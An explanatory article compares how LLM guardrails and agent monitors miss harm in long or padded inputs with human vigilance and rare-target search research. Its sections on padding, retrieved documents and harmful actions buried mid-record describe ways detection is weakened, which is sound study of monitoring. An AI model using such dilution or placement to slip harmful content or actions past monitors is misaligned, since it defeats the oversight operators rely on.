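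These measurements aren't enough to show that Llama Guard 3 requires more evidence to flag harm in long texts. The harmless passages come from the same benchmarks as the harmful ones, and some of those benchmarks, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, deliberately include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Padding could make dangerous-sounding words less noticeable in these passages too. The distributions of evidence for harmful and harmless passages would then both shift downwards, and a fixed threshold would produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Because d' and c only locate the threshold relative to the two distributions, we can't use them to tell whether the threshold rose or the distributions shifted.

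The loss of sensitivity matters more for anyone hoping to fix the guardrail by loosening its threshold. To catch 66% of harmful passages again at a d' of 1.05, Llama Guard 3 would need a threshold where z(F) = 0.416 − 1.05, or about −0.63. Its false-alarm rate would then be 26%, up from 8% at the same hit rate in short texts. Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode would have to flag about 47% of harmless texts to regain its original 88% hit rate.

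### How far to trust these values

The formulas assume that the harmful and harmless curves are equally wide. Qwen3Guard-Gen lets us check this because its strict and loose modes apply two thresholds to the same evidence. It sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and a "controversial" verdict counts as a flag only in strict mode. Strict mode flags more text, so despite its name it has the looser threshold in signal detection terms.

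At 256 words, switching from loose to strict mode raises z(H) by 1.00 but z(F) by only 0.77. If the curves were equally wide, both would rise by the same amount. Because they aren't, d' falls when the guardrail flags fewer texts, even if it separates the texts just as well. If we extend the line through the two modes to the false-alarm rate that strict mode had in the longest texts, the short-text d' would be about 2.0 instead of 2.19. The unequal widths therefore explain roughly a fifth of the fall from 2.19 to 1.24.

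We can show that the rest is real without assuming anything about the curves. In loose mode at 256 words, Qwen3Guard-Gen caught 57% of harmful passages with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. In strict mode at 32,768 words, it caught 33% with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Moving a threshold can't make both rates worse, because it raises or lowers hits and false alarms together.

Unreadable outputs are a bigger problem for some rows. WildGuard's d' at the longest length is about −2.9, an artefact of counting unreadable outputs as misses on harmful inputs and as false alarms on harmless ones. Taken literally, it would mean that WildGuard reliably flagged harmless texts and passed harmful ones. A deployed system couldn't treat the two cases differently, because it has no labels showing which inputs are harmful. It would have to either block every text without a readable verdict or let them all through,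 and either choice would move the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the same direction.

Even GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which appears to be the most robust of the 15, failed to give a readable verdict on 6.5% of the longest inputs. If those failures were spread evenly across harmful and harmless inputs, excluding them gives a hit rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of about 15%, and raises d' from 1.33 to 1.69. If such failures were rare in short texts, most of the model's apparent loss of sensitivity may come from trouble producing an answer in the right format. For ShieldGemma-9B, d' can't be calculated at the longest lengths, because the model flagged no inputs, harmful or harmless, from 16,384 words onwards.

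### Where the passage sits and what surrounds it

Guardrails missed more harmful passages in the middle of a text than at its ends. In users' requests of 256 words, the average hit rate was about 7 points higher at the two ends than at the three positions in between. At 16,384 words, the gap was 31 points. In models' responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and guardrails caught harm most often at the start of the response at every length.

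The advantage of the end position partly disappeared in the longest inputs. Hit rates for requests at the very end fell from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768, though unreadable outputs make that figure harder to interpret. Position also matters far more for some guardrails than others. The gap between edges and middle was 44 points for NemotronReasoning-4B at 8,192 and 16,384 words, whereas Chen and colleagues class GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard as robust. Tests that always put the harmful passage first would therefore overstate the performance of some guardrails but not others.

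The subject of the padding made only a small difference. Guardrails caught 1.7 to 4.5 points more when the Wikipedia text was on a subject close to the passage's than when it was random. Lu and colleagues found the opposite for chatbots, which were least safe with related documents. However, such documents could help a chatbot write its answer, and a guardrail doesn't write one. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the idea of risk active, but they compared only hit rates here, so the guardrails may have been flagging more of everything, including harmless text.

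The decline also occurs in text other than English encyclopedia prose. The researchers surrounded 800 of the passages with real chatbot conversations, computer code, or Chinese Wikipedia text, then ran six of the guardrails on the results.

| Padding | Hit rate at 256 words | Hit rate at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 69% | 27% |
| Code | 84% | 49% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 39% |

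Conversations are probably the most realistic of LongGuard's input types for a chatbot's guardrail, and they produced the lowest hit rates and the largest fall. All the inputs are still artificial, because the harmful request is unrelated to the text around it. In a real conversation, earlier messages might make a request's purpose clearer or help to disguise it. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the loss to dilution, based on a control condition and an analysis of the models' attention.

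### Harmless documents that a chatbot has looked up

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the guardrail reads the combined text, it routinely receives padding. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how the added documents affect guardrails' verdicts. It covered Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, plus two general OpenAI models prompted to act as guardrails, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B.

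The researchers gave each guardrail 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with the five Wikipedia documents that best matched the query. Adding the documents flipped an average of 10.9% of verdicts between safe and unsafe. The flip rate ranged from 3% to 24% across the guardrails and was highest for Llama Guard 4. The average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Since every query was harmful, each flip was either a new miss or a new catch, so about 9.1% of the verdicts must have turned into misses and 1.8% into catches.

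Harmless documents sometimes help a guardrail detect harm, but they make it miss harm about five times as often. The researchers also tested 1,569 harmless queries, chosen because they sound harmful, and guardrail verdicts flipped on about 14% of them. A flip on a harmless query can create a false alarm or remove one, so we can't tell from an overall flip rate whether the documents reduced sensitivity or shifted the criterion.

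Adding one retrieved document was enough to change many verdicts, and adding more made little further difference. In LongGuard, by contrast, most guardrails got steadily worse as the text grew. Two differences between the tests might explain this. She et al. combined the query and the documents in a fixed template, which could make the query easier to find than a passage dropped into the middle of an article. They also stopped at ten documents, whereas LongGuard's longest inputs are the length of a short book.

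The same guardrails also judged 54,179 responses from eight language models. Adding the documents to the query or removing them, while keeping the response the same, flipped 8.4% of verdicts on average. But the guardrails ranked differently than they had on queries. Llama Guard 4, the least steady of all five on queries, was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on responses, while GPT-oss-20B fell from second to last. A guardrail that passes a test on users' queries may therefore still be unreliable on responses, so an operator who uses it for both needs to test it on both.

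She and colleagues had no independent safety labels for the responses, so the flips there measure inconsistency, and we can't say how many were mistakes. But when the query and response haven't changed, at least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong. An operator with plenty of real traffic and no labels can therefore use flip rates as a simple warning that a guardrail is sensitive to padding.

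### Monitors reading an agent's record

A monitor's hit rate can be even more misleading than a guardrail's. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer support desk. He inserted faults into correct runs by an agent, then showed a 14-billion-parameter language model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the model received the same text with and without the fault. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean runs just as often.

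The model flagged up to three quarters of the faults that it had no way of detecting, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so its hit rate alone was misleading. When the prompt gave the same model the right information and told it to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean runs.

Monitors that miss less harm often raise more false alarms. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, paired 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with harmless counterparts and found this trade-off in most of the 22 models they tested as monitors.

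The most relevant evidence about length comes from *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026). Martin and Roger point out that the records of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 whether a record contained any harmful action by the agent. When a subtly harmful action came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the models missed it 2 to 30 times as often as when they read it without the added activity. Those records were about twenty times as long as LongGuard's longest inputs. The models were among the strongest available at the time, so the weakness isn't limited to small guardrails.

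An operator needs the miss rates themselves to tell which monitor is best in long records, because the ratio of long-record to short-record misses is little help. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a monitor that misses 30 times as much in long records must have missed no more than about 3% in short ones. A monitor whose miss rate only doubles might have gone from 40% to 80%.

Martin and Roger also tried more obvious harmful actions. All three models detected these much less often in a long record than in a short one, and none caught every case at the longer length. As with LongGuard's guardrails, detection was worst when the harmful action was in the middle. In one condition with harmless activity on both sides, the detection rate fell to 5% for a monitor that answered without reasoning first. The rate fell much less for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

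More reasoning usually raised the hit rate, with exceptions. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the harmless activity came before the subtle action, and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget it was given. In the test with retrieved documents, greater reasoning effort reduced GPT-oss-120B's flips by only about half a point for queries and 1.5 points for responses. GPT-oss-20B used up its tokens while reasoning and failed to reach a verdict in around a fifth of cases. Reasoning seems to help more with searching a very long record than with keeping a verdict stable on a short query with a few documents, but the two tests used different models, so the task may not explain the difference.

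It is hard to say how much of the monitors' increase in misses came from a loss of sensitivity, because Martin and Roger didn't measure the false-alarm rate precisely. They adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean records, but in that range small differences in the false-alarm rate change d' a great deal. A monitor that catches half of the harmful actions has a d' of 2.05 if its false-alarm rate is 2%, and 3.09 if it is 0.1%. That difference is about as large as the whole loss of sensitivity in most of LongGuard's guardrails. If the monitors raised fewer false alarms in long records, as most of those guardrails did, a stricter criterion could explain part of the increase in misses.

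Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found that some monitors rate harmless records as more suspicious as the records get longer. A prompt that keeps false alarms below 2% on short harmless records may therefore exceed that rate on long ones, and the only way to find out is to run the monitor on harmless records of the same length.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found that monitors vary in their robustness to length, and that a monitor's scores on short sessions do not predict how robust it is.

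## Testing for decline over time, as in human vigilance

Guardrails and monitors miss more harm in long inputs, and people miss more signals late in a long watch. If both have the same cause, a detector should get worse the longer it works, even when the items it judges stay equally difficult.

In 1943 the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more and more signals as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on the workload of tank crews and similar teams. Mackworth recreated the job in a laboratory, where observers watched a hand move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional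 double jump. There were about 12 double jumps per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, and a watch usually lasted two hours.

Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes. Later experiments found the same early drop. At least half of the final loss typically occurs within 15 minutes, and the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three early laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to just over 50%.

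Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline in observers, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

### What changes in the observer

The first two teams to apply signal detection theory to the decline, both in 1963, disagreed. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers kept their sensitivity but adopted a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

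To reconcile such results, Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly, roughly one every 2.5 seconds or faster, and the observer also has to compare each event with a remembered standard. In his own experiment, people listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which requires no memory of earlier sounds. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual. Sensitivity fell only for the people comparing loudness at the faster rate. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four conditions, which suggests that everyone's criterion became stricter.

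In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions, and concluded that lost sensitivity was much more common than this. The average drop was 0.73 in units of each experiment's own statistical noise, and the great majority of conditions showed some drop. The size of the drop still depended on the task. When observers compared a physical property with a remembered standard, the predicted drop rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they judged symbols such as digits and letters, a faster rate increased the drop only if they didn't need to remember a standard.

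David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this lost sensitivity was a measurement artifact. In most modern vigilance tasks, people make so few false alarms that a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate, which looks like lost sensitivity.

Suppose an observer's true d' stays at 3 while the criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. If we test one block of 50 non-targets at each criterion, we will probably see no false alarms in either. The usual correction for zero false alarms gives both blocks a rate of 1%. The calculated d' then drops from about 2.8 to 2.3, although the observer has lost no sensitivity.

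To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, they added words for other creatures that might tempt people into false alarms, and made these lures exactly as common as the targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers calculated it from all the words, but not when they used only the targets and lures. In that second analysis, the criterion still became stricter.

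In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied that Thomson and colleagues had misread earlier research and relied on a new, untypical task. But Thomson and colleagues' result seems to hold up. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online?* (2019) reports that a laboratory replication with 130 people found the same result when the researchers used nonparametric and corrected measures of detection. *The vigilance decrement* describes a large study with a different task, which also found that sensitivity fell only in people whose false-alarm rate was already close to zero. The review nevertheless rejects the idea that sensitivity never declines, and recommends repeating the work of Parasuraman and See with measures that avoid the problem.

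A third possibility is that people sometimes stop watching altogether. If an observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% daydreams through a fifth of the items and reports nothing during them, the two rates fall to 67% and 13%. The calculated d' drops from 2 to 1.6 and c rises from 0 to 0.35, although neither has changed for the items the observer watches.

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are only two numbers, so they can't separate the effects of sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guessing. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani separated them by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lost sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its ceiling, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals, and guesses raise its floor.

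McCarley and Yamani's first study found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Most later work with this method has found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. The largest test is in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, where 356 people judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against it. They also found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer "yes" guesses, and traced an earlier report of lost sensitivity to a badly specified model. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* likewise attributes falling detection to criterion shifts, lapses and changed guessing.

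These tasks are all visual, and judging text is different. The closest human experiment is probably in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged which of two overlapping distributions they came from. A fifth of the trials were signals. Between the first and last four minutes, people lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often, but their estimates on the other trials became more precise. These changes were small and partly offset each other, so overall performance hardly changed.

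Current evidence therefore suggests that human vigilance declines mostly because people adopt a stricter criterion and have more lapses, though they may also lose sensitivity in some demanding tasks. In Chen and colleagues' test, by contrast, all ten guardrails whose scores could be clearly interpreted lost substantial sensitivity in long text. Outputs with no readable verdict might be roughly equivalent to lapses, but those ten guardrails produced almost none.

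### Why people decline

The oldest of the popular explanations is that keeping watch uses up a limited mental resource. If so, performance should decline faster on harder tasks and in tired observers, and some experiments have found both. Because the resource supports perception, this explanation also predicts that sensitivity falls, so the curve-fitting studies count against it. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory qualitative and vague, which makes it hard to refute.

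A second group of theories attributes the decline to boredom. On this account, a monotonous task fails to hold the observer's attention, which drifts to their own thoughts. The decline should therefore be worst when the task is dull, and making the task more varied should help. Hemmerich and colleagues' review cites support for both predictions, and people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on. In one version, which Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015, the amount of mental resource stays constant, but control over how it is used weakens.

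According to the opportunity-cost account, vigilance declines because anyone watching a dial could be doing something else. As the session continues, the observer unconsciously weighs the benefit of watching against the alternatives and increasingly favors the alternatives. Rewards should therefore restore performance. Hemmerich and colleagues report that they do so only briefly, so declining willingness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

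Expectation may explain the stricter criterion more directly. People often start a session expecting more targets than there are, and adjust when few appear. Angus Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies supported this idea. If it is correct, people who know from the start how rare targets are should show less decline, because the decline would come from learning the base rate rather than from the passage of time.

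These explanations are compatible, and most researchers have stopped looking for a single cause. Low arousal probably also contributes, since stimulants reversed the decline in rats and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders.

### From the laboratory to real inspection work

The laboratory decline depends heavily on the task. Louder or longer signals reduce it. When one team trained people until a task became automatic, the decline disappeared. Experiments that gave people more to watch had conflicting results. In one, people monitored three displays at once, and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

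In 1984 Joel Warm and colleagues reported that the decline could even reverse. They showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the target was any pair differing by no more than one, but gradually rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Another team could not reproduce the rise, and See's combined analysis suggested that it occurs only under very particular conditions.

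Drivers supervising automated cars and people doing surveillance or military monitoring also detect less over time. Some psychologists therefore go too far when they suspect that the decline comes largely from laboratory rules, which make people do a tedious job with no consequences. But the evidence from two of the most studied inspection jobs is much less alarming than Mackworth's results.

European Union rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before a 10-minute break or a different task. According to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes during those 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) ran a four-month field study, reported in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, to find out whether screeners could safely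 work for longer. Officers in a screening room away from the passengers inspected images of cabin baggage for up to an hour. The research institute CASRA (2023) concluded in its newsletter that 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if officers could stop early when their concentration faded.

If tired screeners can stop, the longest sessions come more often from people who are still alert, so average performance can hold up even though some individuals are declining. The finding supports a longer limit with freedom to stop, but not a compulsory 40 minutes. Airports also usually measure screeners by projecting fictional weapons onto real images and recording how many they catch. Unless the airport also counts false alarms, this hit rate can't distinguish a screener who has become worse at detecting weapons from one who has adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them.

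Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which mammogram readers' sensitivity to signs of cancer did not decrease with time. They suggest that high stakes keep readers engaged. A mammogram also stays on the screen while the reader examines it, whereas a clock hand's double jump lasts an instant and can be missed in a moment of inattention. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when the signal stays in view.

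A document stays in view, as a radiologist's images do, so a radiologist working through a pile of images is a better human comparison for a guardrail than a radar operator. Radiologists are also among the people for whom the evidence of decline over time is weakest.

### Why a model has no shift to get tired in

Suppose a guardrail screens 10,000 messages in a day. Its answer to each one depends on its weights (the numbers fixed by training), the text in its context, and any randomness in how it chooses its output. Judging a message doesn't change the weights. If the operator also starts each message with a fresh context, earlier messages can't affect later answers, so a given message is equally likely to be flagged whether it comes first or ten-thousandth.

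Whatever its other weaknesses, a model with fixed weights and a fresh context for each case cannot decline over a shift, because nothing carries over from one case to the next. Every proposed cause of the decline in people depends on something carrying over, such as a depleted resource, a growing urge to do something else or a memory of how few targets have appeared.

Real systems can break these conditions. A developer may replace the model during the day, a monitor may keep notes from earlier cases and read them with each new one, or the messages may become harder in the evening. If a monitor's hit rate falls over a day, the operator can investigate by submitting the same labelled items every hour, each with a fresh context. If the hit rate on these items stays level, the live traffic has changed. If it falls too, something in the system has changed or is carrying information over between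 cases, and the operator should look for that before blaming fatigue.

Within a single context, the only counterpart of elapsed time is the accumulating text. If an agent waits an hour for a program to finish and then continues from the same text, it is in the same position as if it had waited a second. A pause would therefore not help the agent, although a break can restore a human watcher's attention. Clearing the context might help, but only by changing what the model reads.

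Most guardrails classify the whole text once instead of making a series of judgments within one context, so they assess a harmful sentence near the end at the same moment as one near the beginning. A vigilance decline would also make detection worst at the end of a text, but Chen and colleagues' guardrails and Martin and Roger's monitors did worst in the middle.

The closest machine equivalent of a human's watch shift is a detector that gives many verdicts within one growing context. Examples are a streaming guardrail that checks a response as it appears and a monitor that comments on an agent's actions one after another. The amount of text before the current item and the number of judgments already made grow together, so either could explain a decline in the detector's performance. A long run of "safe" verdicts might make another "safe" more likely, just as one careless reply in a conversation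 can make another more likely.

### Separating earlier judgments from earlier text

A tester can separate the two by varying them independently. The table shows a simple design in which the detector judges a series of harmless items before the test item.

| | 20,000 tokens of earlier text | 200,000 tokens of earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 earlier judgments | 10 items of 2,000 tokens | 10 items of 20,000 tokens |
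| 100 earlier judgments | 100 items of 200 tokens | 100 items of 2,000 tokens |

The final item is the same in all four cells. The tester needs several hundred harmful versions of it, and several hundred harmless ones to count false alarms. The instructions should be repeated just before the final item, because otherwise they would be ten times as far from it in the longer condition. The verdicts have to be short, because 100 long ones would add noticeably to the text.

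The tester can also write the correct verdicts for the earlier items into the context instead of having the model produce them, so that every model in the test has the same history. With a human observer this would ruin the experiment, because judging 100 items takes much more effort than reading 100 answers. But a language model that continues from a given text has no separate memory of having written part of it, so the same words have the same effect whoever wrote them.

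If misses increase from left to right in the table but not from top to bottom, the amount of text is responsible. The cause could still be dilution of the harmful passage, and to check, the tester would have to repeat the passage in proportion to the length of the text. If misses increase from top to bottom, the earlier judgments matter even when the total amount of text is the same.

A loss of that second kind would look more like the human decline, but the model may instead have learned from the context that harmful items are rare, since all the earlier ones were harmless. To check this, the tester can replace some of the earlier items with correctly labelled harmful ones and run the test again. If the misses disappear, the model was responding to the mix of items rather than their number. The earlier items also differ in length between rows, so a careful tester would add a condition that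 presents the same short items without asking for a verdict on each.

None of the studies of refusals, guardrails and monitors described so far varied both factors in this way. Sun and colleagues' experiment came closest, and all seven of its models became safer after a run of harmless tasks, the opposite of a vigilance decline. A monitor might behave differently, because detecting harm in a record is a different task from refusing a request. Still, these results don't fit a simple rule that models perform worse with repeated work.

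### Has "cognitive fatigue" earned its name?

One paper does use the language of tiredness. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, set out to measure how a model's output deteriorates while the model is writing. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals, which they calculate after every new token:

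- how little attention the model's last layer gives to the start of the prompt
- how far the next-token probabilities are from a "healthy" level of uncertainty, either because the model is too sure of the next token or because it is too unsure
- how far the model's internal state has moved from its state at the end of the prompt

Each signal becomes a penalty between 0 and 1. The index is 0.40 times the attention penalty, plus 0.35 times the uncertainty penalty, plus 0.25 times the movement penalty. The researchers chose the weights in advance on theoretical grounds.

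They studied nine openly available models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but did most of the work on one, OPT-2.7B, which Meta released in 2022. That model produced 27,405 answers to questions from three standard collections, each answer at most 120 tokens long, or about a short paragraph.

The index does track repetitive writing. Its correlation with the amount of repetition was between 0.82 and 0.86 in the paper's tables, although the abstract gives 0.94. Given one answer from the most repetitive quarter and one from the rest, the index ranks the repetitive one higher about 98% of the time. Uncertainty alone does so about 95% of the time, so the other signals add little. The result is also partly circular, as Marwah and colleagues acknowledge, because a model stuck in a loop usually has very low uncertainty about its next word.

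The attention signal ranked the repetitive answer higher only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Answers with less attention to the prompt therefore tended to be less repetitive. If fatigue were a drift away from the instructions, they should have been more repetitive. This signal has the largest weight in the index.

The timing doesn't resemble fatigue either. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then slowly after that. When the researchers lengthened the prompt from 192 tokens to 1,446 with neutral filler, attention to the start of the prompt was close to zero from the beginning of the answer, whereas fatigue would have developed as the answer went on. Length explains that result more simply, because a model's attention weights always add up to one, and a longer text spreads them over more tokens.

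The filler experiment is relevant to padding because it shows harmless text drawing attention away from the instructions. But it didn't test whether the models became worse at detecting or refusing anything harmful. The only result related to safety was that Llama-2-13B-Chat began repeating stock refusals, which the researchers call a form of "safety fatigue". Refusing everything makes a model unhelpful, but it doesn't let harmful requests through.

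Marwah and colleagues describe the name as an intentional analogy, warn against taking it literally, and say that the index measures correlated symptoms, not an internal mechanism. "Repetition risk" would be a more accurate name for what they validated. Justifying a comparison with human vigilance would require showing that detection falls as the number of earlier judgments rises, while the amount and mix of text stay fixed.

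Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, took a prediction from vigilance research but not the explanation behind it. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, repeatedly called a tool that failed on between 20% and 0.01% of calls. Mao expected the models to say more about a failure as failures became rarer, and then much less once they were extremely rare. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at about 28 words, at a failure rate of 5%, and leveled off at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates.

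The study measured the length of explanations and the models' stated confidence, so it has no hit rate and can't show whether rare failures went unnoticed. The main run produced no failures at the three lowest rates, so Mao added a second run that guaranteed them. The models saw only a limited window of recent history plus a summary, so they probably couldn't tell one failure in 1,000 from one in 10,000. Mao doesn't claim that the human mechanism operates in the models, and describes a language model as a "stateless next-token predictor".

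## How rarity makes people miss targets: laboratory, airport and radiology studies

A document stays in view while a guardrail checks it. When a signal stays in view, people's performance hardly declines over a watch, but they still miss rare targets in pictures they can study for as long as they like. In that respect, the low-prevalence effect matches a guardrail's misses more closely than the vigilance decrement does.

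In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for a tool among other everyday objects in pictures loosely resembling baggage X-rays. They answered "present" or "absent" for each picture, then learned whether they were right. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The researchers suggested that a long run of correct "absent" answers encourages people to stop searching sooner, until they give up in less time than it usually takes to find a target.

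Wolfe described a similar result for WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011). When X-rays of 20 bags that contain weapons are mixed with X-rays of 20 harmless bags, a typical volunteer misses about four of the weapons. When the same 20 are mixed into a pile of 1,000, the volunteer misses eight or nine, though only the proportion of bags with weapons changes. Researchers have found the same tendency in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

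### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

When targets become rare, false alarms usually fall along with hits, which suggests that people adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between low target rates (1% to 30%) and rates near 50%. People's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at the low rates, a very large effect for psychology. Their d', which measures how well they distinguish targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change.

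The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, as happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The researchers also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the publications didn't give enough data. They still expect nearly any new study to find a shift in the same direction.

People also answer "absent" faster when targets are rare, which a stricter criterion can't explain. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) therefore proposed two thresholds in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. On their account, a searcher looks at items one at a time and judges whether there is enough evidence to call each one a target. If no item passes, the searcher continues until reaching a quitting threshold, then answers "absent". Rarity makes the criterion stricter and makes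 the searcher quit sooner. A screener can then miss a gun by looking at it and taking it for something else, or by moving on before looking at it.

A simpler theory is that people get fast and careless with whichever key they press most. To test it, Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of simulated bags, so that "present" became the usual answer. False alarms rose, which fits either theory. But if people were just getting careless, they would also have answered "present" faster, and they didn't. They became much slower to answer "absent", presumably because someone who expects a weapon keeps looking for it.

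In another experiment, they varied the base rate in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and response times for "absent" answers followed the wave, but d' and response times for "present" answers did not.

Eye tracking shows that people miss some targets because they never look at them, and others despite looking at them. Searchers look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets to searches that never reached the target, and reports that more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss are in areas they never looked at. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* notes that people also tend to miss rare targets they have looked at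 directly.

### Misses that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff, two psychologists at Duke University, offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They argued that people often do see the rare target, but only after pressing "absent". They had 20 young adults search for tools in a task much like the 2005 one, without feedback. Half could reverse their previous answer by pressing an extra key during the next display.

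| Displays with a tool | Misses, no corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 27% | 10% |

When targets were rarest, the people who could correct their responses reversed well over half of their misses, and rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect on misses. People without the extra key also seemed to notice some of their errors. After missing a rare tool, they spent 161 milliseconds longer on the next display than on the one before it, although they hadn't been told they were wrong.

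Fleck and Mitroff's data don't fully support their conclusion that rarity doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer. Each group had only ten people, who each saw just 20 tools when tools were rarest, so the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

The false alarms also suggest that haste was not the only cause of the extra misses. To raise misses from 10% to 31% by pressing "absent" too early at random, people would have had to do so on about 23% of displays. This would also have removed about 23% of their false alarms, lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.70% to about 0.54%, but the rate fell to 0.06%. Quitting the search early at random does not explain this drop either, because it would also remove hits and false alarms in equal proportion.

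A stricter criterion fits these figures much better. The averages for the group that couldn't make corrections give a d' of about 3.7 at all three base rates, while c rises from 0.59 to 0.98 and then 1.37 as the base rate falls. These values are rough, since the whole group made only about seven false alarms at the highest base rate and six at the lowest. But the lowest rate had nearly ten times as many displays without a tool, so the fall in the false-alarm rate is hard to attribute to chance.

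Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with harder searches, in which people still missed rare targets even when they could take an answer back. Wolfe's group had also tried giving "speeding tickets" to volunteers who answered too quickly. The volunteers slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that the slowdown may have been too short, or that people may have just waited before starting to search.

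Slips of the finger probably account for many misses in easy, fast searches, but they are a poor explanation for misses in radiology. Fleck and Mitroff point out that their volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Airport screeners spend about three to five seconds on a bag, so the chance to call a bag back could help them more than a similar chance would help radiologists.

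### Targets that almost never appear

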